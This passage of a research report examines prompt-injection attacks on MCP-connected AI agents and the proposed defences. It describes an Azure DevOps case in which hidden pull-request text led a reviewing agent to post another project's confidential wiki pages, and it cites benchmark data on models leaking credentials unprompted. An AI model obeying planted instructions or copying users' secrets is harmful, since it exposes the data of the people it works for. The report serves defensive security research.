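The second case is from July 2026 and involves Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how researchers hid instructions in a comment in a pull request's description. The website doesn't display such comments, so a human reviewer wouldn't see the instructions, but Microsoft's MCP server passed the full text to the model. When a developer asked an AI agent to review the pull request, the agent copied confidential wiki pages from a different project, which the attacker couldn't access, and posted them on the attacker's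 pull request.

This attack was also a proof of concept, although Aviatrix, a security company, calls it an "incident". The researchers reported it to Microsoft, which acknowledged it. The attacker must already have access to one of the organization's projects, whereas a public post is enough in the original study. That makes a contractor or a compromised account a more likely source than a stranger. But as Underhill noted, some teams have an agent review every pull request automatically, and there the attack could run without anyone asking for a review.

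## The proposed defences and how well they hold up

Zhao and colleagues propose five defenses against attacks like these, describing them all in a few short paragraphs. They did not build or test any of them, so evidence on whether the defenses work has to come from other research.

Three of the proposals concern MCP and its hosts. Context-tool isolation would separate outside text from instructions, so that the agent could read a fetched page without following any commands in it. Privilege minimization would run sensitive tools in sandboxes, label them with what they can do, and require the user's explicit consent. Cross-tool auditing would monitor the sequence of tool calls for suspicious patterns, even when each call looks harmless.

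The later version of the paper adds two proposals for the models themselves. Developers could train or prompt a model to treat tool results as untrusted. They could also teach it to recognize risky transitions, such as going from a web search to a local file, and to stop or ask for confirmation.

Each defense would interrupt the theft of the configuration file at a different point, and each could also obstruct something the user wants.

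| Proposal | Where it would stop the theft | What it needs to know | A legitimate request it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-tool isolation | After the search, before the post can trigger another tool call | Which text came from outside | "Follow the setup instructions on this page" |
| Privilege minimization | At the request to read the configuration file | Which tools and files the task requires | Emailing a summary of a web page together with a local file |
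| Cross-tool auditing | At the email, once a search and a file read have come before it | The earlier calls, and whether the user wanted them | The same email |
| Distrust of tool results | When the model reads the post | Which sentences in its context are the user's instructions | "Do the tasks on the list my colleague sent" |
| Checks on risky transitions | Before the model asks for the file | Whether this transition is normal for the task | Comparing a web page with a local file |

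Isolation is the easiest of these defences for software to enforce, because the host made the tool call and can identify where the text came from. The others depend to some degree on what the user intended, which is much harder to check.

### Isolating outside text

The best-developed forms of isolation predate the study. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents one, CaMeL, which extends an earlier idea of Willison's. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads the outside text and extracts whatever the program needs, but it can't call tools. For the question about the conference, the program would search for posts and summarize them. The planted post would reach only the second model, so the post couldn't add a step to the program that reads a file.

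CaMeL also attaches labels to data, as does FIDES, the system in Costa and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Software copies each label to anything derived from the data. Some labels record whether an outsider could have written the data, and others record who may see it. In a simple system of this kind, the theft would go as follows:

1. The search tool returns the posts, and the host labels them untrusted and public.
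2. The model reads the posts and asks for the configuration file. Untrusted text may have influenced this request, so the host labels the request untrusted as well and can refuse it.
3. If the host allows the request, it labels the file's contents private.
4. The model writes an email containing the keys, and the email inherits the private label.
5. The host compares that label with the recipient. The attacker isn't among the people allowed to see the file, so the host blocks the email.

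Ordinary code makes both checks, so an attacker can't get past them with more persuasive wording. But someone has to decide which files are private and who may receive them. Labels also spread quickly, so once the model has read one web page, a crude system would treat everything it does next as untrusted, including sending an email the user asked for. CaMeL avoids some of this because it takes the plan from the user's request. It has more trouble when the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, since it can't plan those steps before reading them.

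Debenedetti and colleagues reported that, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Blunter isolation costs more. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured what happens when a host restricts the flow of data between MCP servers:

| Rule for data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
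|---|---|---|
| No restriction (MCP's default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Their threat model is different, because the attacker controls one of the victim's servers. They also assume that users read each request carefully. The middle row is probably too optimistic, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command.

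Maloyan and Namiot's MCP extension, AttestMCP, adds certificates stating what each server may do, signed messages, and limits on data passing between servers. They report that it cut attacks across servers from 61.3% to 8.7%. But they write that the extension asks the user by default, which would correspond to 31.7% in their comparison. The 8.7% figure may therefore describe the strict version, which kept more than a third of tasks from being completed.

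A more relevant result for parasitic toolchain attacks is that the extension reduced the success rate from 47.8% to 18.4% for attacks that place instructions in fetched content. The researchers concluded that the protocol can't prevent the remaining attacks because the content arrives through legitimate channels.

In the same project, across 847 attack scenarios and three models, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% when the agent called equivalent tools directly. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to MCP's design, including its lack of boundaries between servers. But an agent that calls tools directly may lack these boundaries too, so it's unclear what produced such a large gap.

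In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues describe a weakness in data labels. CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly according to which tool it is and what went into the current call, so the labels can miss data that a dishonest tool kept from an earlier call. In the paper's example, a text-recognition tool keeps a salary sheet and later includes it when handling a request about an invoice, which the labels permit.

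Aun and colleagues run each call in disposable copies of the tool, started from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data its destination is allowed to see. They detected no unauthorized disclosure in 153 attack runs, while weaker defenses leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Most calls needed only one copy and took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method protects against malicious code inside a tool, but a parasitic toolchain attack doesn't need such code. They leave ordinary prompt injection to systems like CaMeL, so their method would supplement data labels, not replace them.

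### Limiting what tools can do

MCP already has rules on consent and tool labels, but they place few firm obligations on hosts. The overview in a draft of the Model Context Protocol specification says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, and the same page treats such words as binding only when they are in capitals. The page also says that MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

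In the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that hosts show users a call's inputs before sending it, partly to prevent data theft. In the example, a host that showed these inputs would let the user see their own keys next to a stranger's email address. A host that runs every call automatically goes against the advice but breaks no absolute requirement.

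Servers can also label their tools with four hints, called annotations, that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Hosts must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The servers in this attack aren't malicious, so false labels aren't the main concern.

The bigger problem is that none of the four hints indicates whether a tool reads private data. A tool that opens local files is "read-only", and hosts commonly use that hint to skip the confirmation step. Such a host could let the agent read the configuration file without asking, so the user's first chance to object would come when the agent tries to send the email.

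In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers cited Willison's trifecta and wrote that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. They advised anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft to use network controls or sandboxing, because hints don't enforce anything. Contributors from GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which could help a host detect a dangerous combination. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists that proposal as a draft.

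The specification released on July 28, 2026 did little about these gaps, although Model Context Protocol (2026) called it the protocol's largest revision since launch. Its main purpose was to remove sessions, so that any copy of a server can handle any request. It also tightened the rules for logging in to servers. The full list, in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), contains nothing that isolates tool results, makes consent binding or adds a label for private data.

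One provision of the July version does support least privilege. A server may limit its list of tools to those the caller's permissions cover, so if a user has given an email server permission only to read messages, the server might never offer a tool for sending them. But this limit applies to an account rather than a task, so someone who sometimes sends email through the agent would still have the sending tool available during a search for conference posts.

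The revision also began phasing out Roots, a feature that told servers which folders to work in. Roots offered little protection. The Model Context Protocol proposal to retire it describes it as "informational guidance" that few hosts supported. Developers are now supposed to specify folders in a server's configuration or in the tool call. Configuring a server to open only one folder could protect the file with the keys, as long as that file is stored elsewhere.

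Nik Kale, who builds agent systems, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the new version shifts enforcement to hosts and developers. One of his concerns is "handles", short strings that servers can now use to track a shopping cart or a browser window. Handles pass through the model's context, so planted text could get an agent to reveal one. Under the specification's guidance, servers with a login should check the caller's authorization every time, which would make a stolen handle useless to an outsider. On a server without a login, the handle alone grants access, and Padilla found many servers that let anyone call their tools.

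Restricting where tools can send data has limits too. Aun and colleagues generated 91 variants of malicious tools and tested them against a list of approved destinations. The list stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used an approved one. Emailing data to an attacker's inbox resembles those 20 cases, because the mail tool contacts only its usual mail service. To stop it, a host would have to check the recipient as well as the service.

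### Looking for dangerous combinations

Zhao and colleagues write that existing scanners, including Snyk Agent Scan, look for malicious servers and can't detect servers that are harmless alone but dangerous together. This was already out of date for Snyk's scanner. In July 2025 its original developer, Invariant Labs, which Snyk had recently bought, announced "toxic flow analysis", a feature meant to find risky combinations of tools.

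A scanner like this can warn users before anything goes wrong, but it would also flag many ordinary setups. Someone who connects an assistant to the web, their files and their email probably does so on purpose. The study's proposal is more ambitious because it would examine the calls an agent actually makes.

The maintainers' March post gives an example of such a rule, which blocks tools that reach the outside world once a session has accessed private data. This would block the email that sends out the stolen data, but it would also stop the user from emailing a web summary with a local file. The two sequences of calls can look identical, so an auditor needs to know who asked for the email and what is in it to tell them apart.

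The host is the natural place for this kind of auditing because it handles the calls to every server. In *MCP-DPT* (2026), Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues mapped existing MCP defences onto six parts of the system, from the model to the directories that distribute servers. Most of the defences protected individual tools, and host coverage was one of the persistent gaps.

### Leaks without an attacker

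An agent can also leak credentials without being attacked. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this with *MCPHunt*, a benchmark in which every server is trustworthy and no text contains hostile instructions. They gave five models 147 tasks using eight servers, including some for files, databases, web browsing and shell commands. They planted fake credentials in the workspace and searched the agent's later tool calls for the same strings. Repeating tasks with different planted values produced 3,615 runs.

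Some tasks required the agent to copy credentials, for example by moving a whole project to a new folder. The researchers separated these from tasks such as writing a summary or report, where the agent could have left the credentials out. In this second group, the models copied credentials in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, which the researchers call policy violations.

The researchers also tested whether system prompt instructions would help. The last three columns below count all copying of credentials, including copying the task required, so they aren't directly comparable with the first column of results.

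| Model | Policy violations | All copying, no warning | With a general privacy reminder | With detailed rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 24.3% | 19.6% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 41.3% | 50.9% | 48.1% | 26.9% |

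In a larger set of runs, the detailed rules reduced GPT-5.4's policy violations from 13.9% to 0.3%, with no apparent loss of usefulness. Under the same rules, MiniMax M2.7 still copied credentials in more than a quarter of its runs. A general reminder had little effect on any of the three models.

GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74.4% of runs where it saved material from a browser, but in none of the runs where it came across them while doing something else. Li and colleagues suggest that a web page is harder to filter than a database, where an agent can leave out a column.

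These leaks are less serious than theft. A credential usually ended up in another file, database or command in the test environment, and no outsider received it. The benchmark didn't include email or cloud storage. But a key in a report can spread much further if somebody shares the report. The search would also miss a credential that the agent had encoded or paraphrased, so the results could undercount leaks.

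Isolating hostile text wouldn't have prevented any of these leaks, because none of them involved hostile text. Labels recording who may see a piece of data could still help, since they apply whether the agent is following an attacker's instructions or leaking data by mistake.

Li and colleagues tested a simple form of this in a small pilot, tracking credentials and intervening when the agent tried to write one somewhere else. In 39 pairs of runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, all on browser tasks, the share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without the guard. The pilot covered only one model on its worst kind of task, and the two sets of runs used slightly different versions of the code. The results suggest that tracking data helps, though this guard still let through more leaks than it prevented.

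### Relying on the model

Warnings seem to be less effective against an attacker. Maloyan and Namiot told models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, but attacks across servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%. They used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a one-sentence instruction, so a newer model with detailed rules might do better. However, the models in MCPHunt did not face an attacker writing text to counteract the warning.

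Training has probably achieved more than prompting, judging by how well the newest models resist injection. The proposed checks on risky transitions closely resemble the automated reviewers that now screen tool calls in Claude Code and Codex, although these reviewers work outside the model doing the task. Some attacks on Codex succeeded even with such a reviewer in the Trajectory Labs tests.
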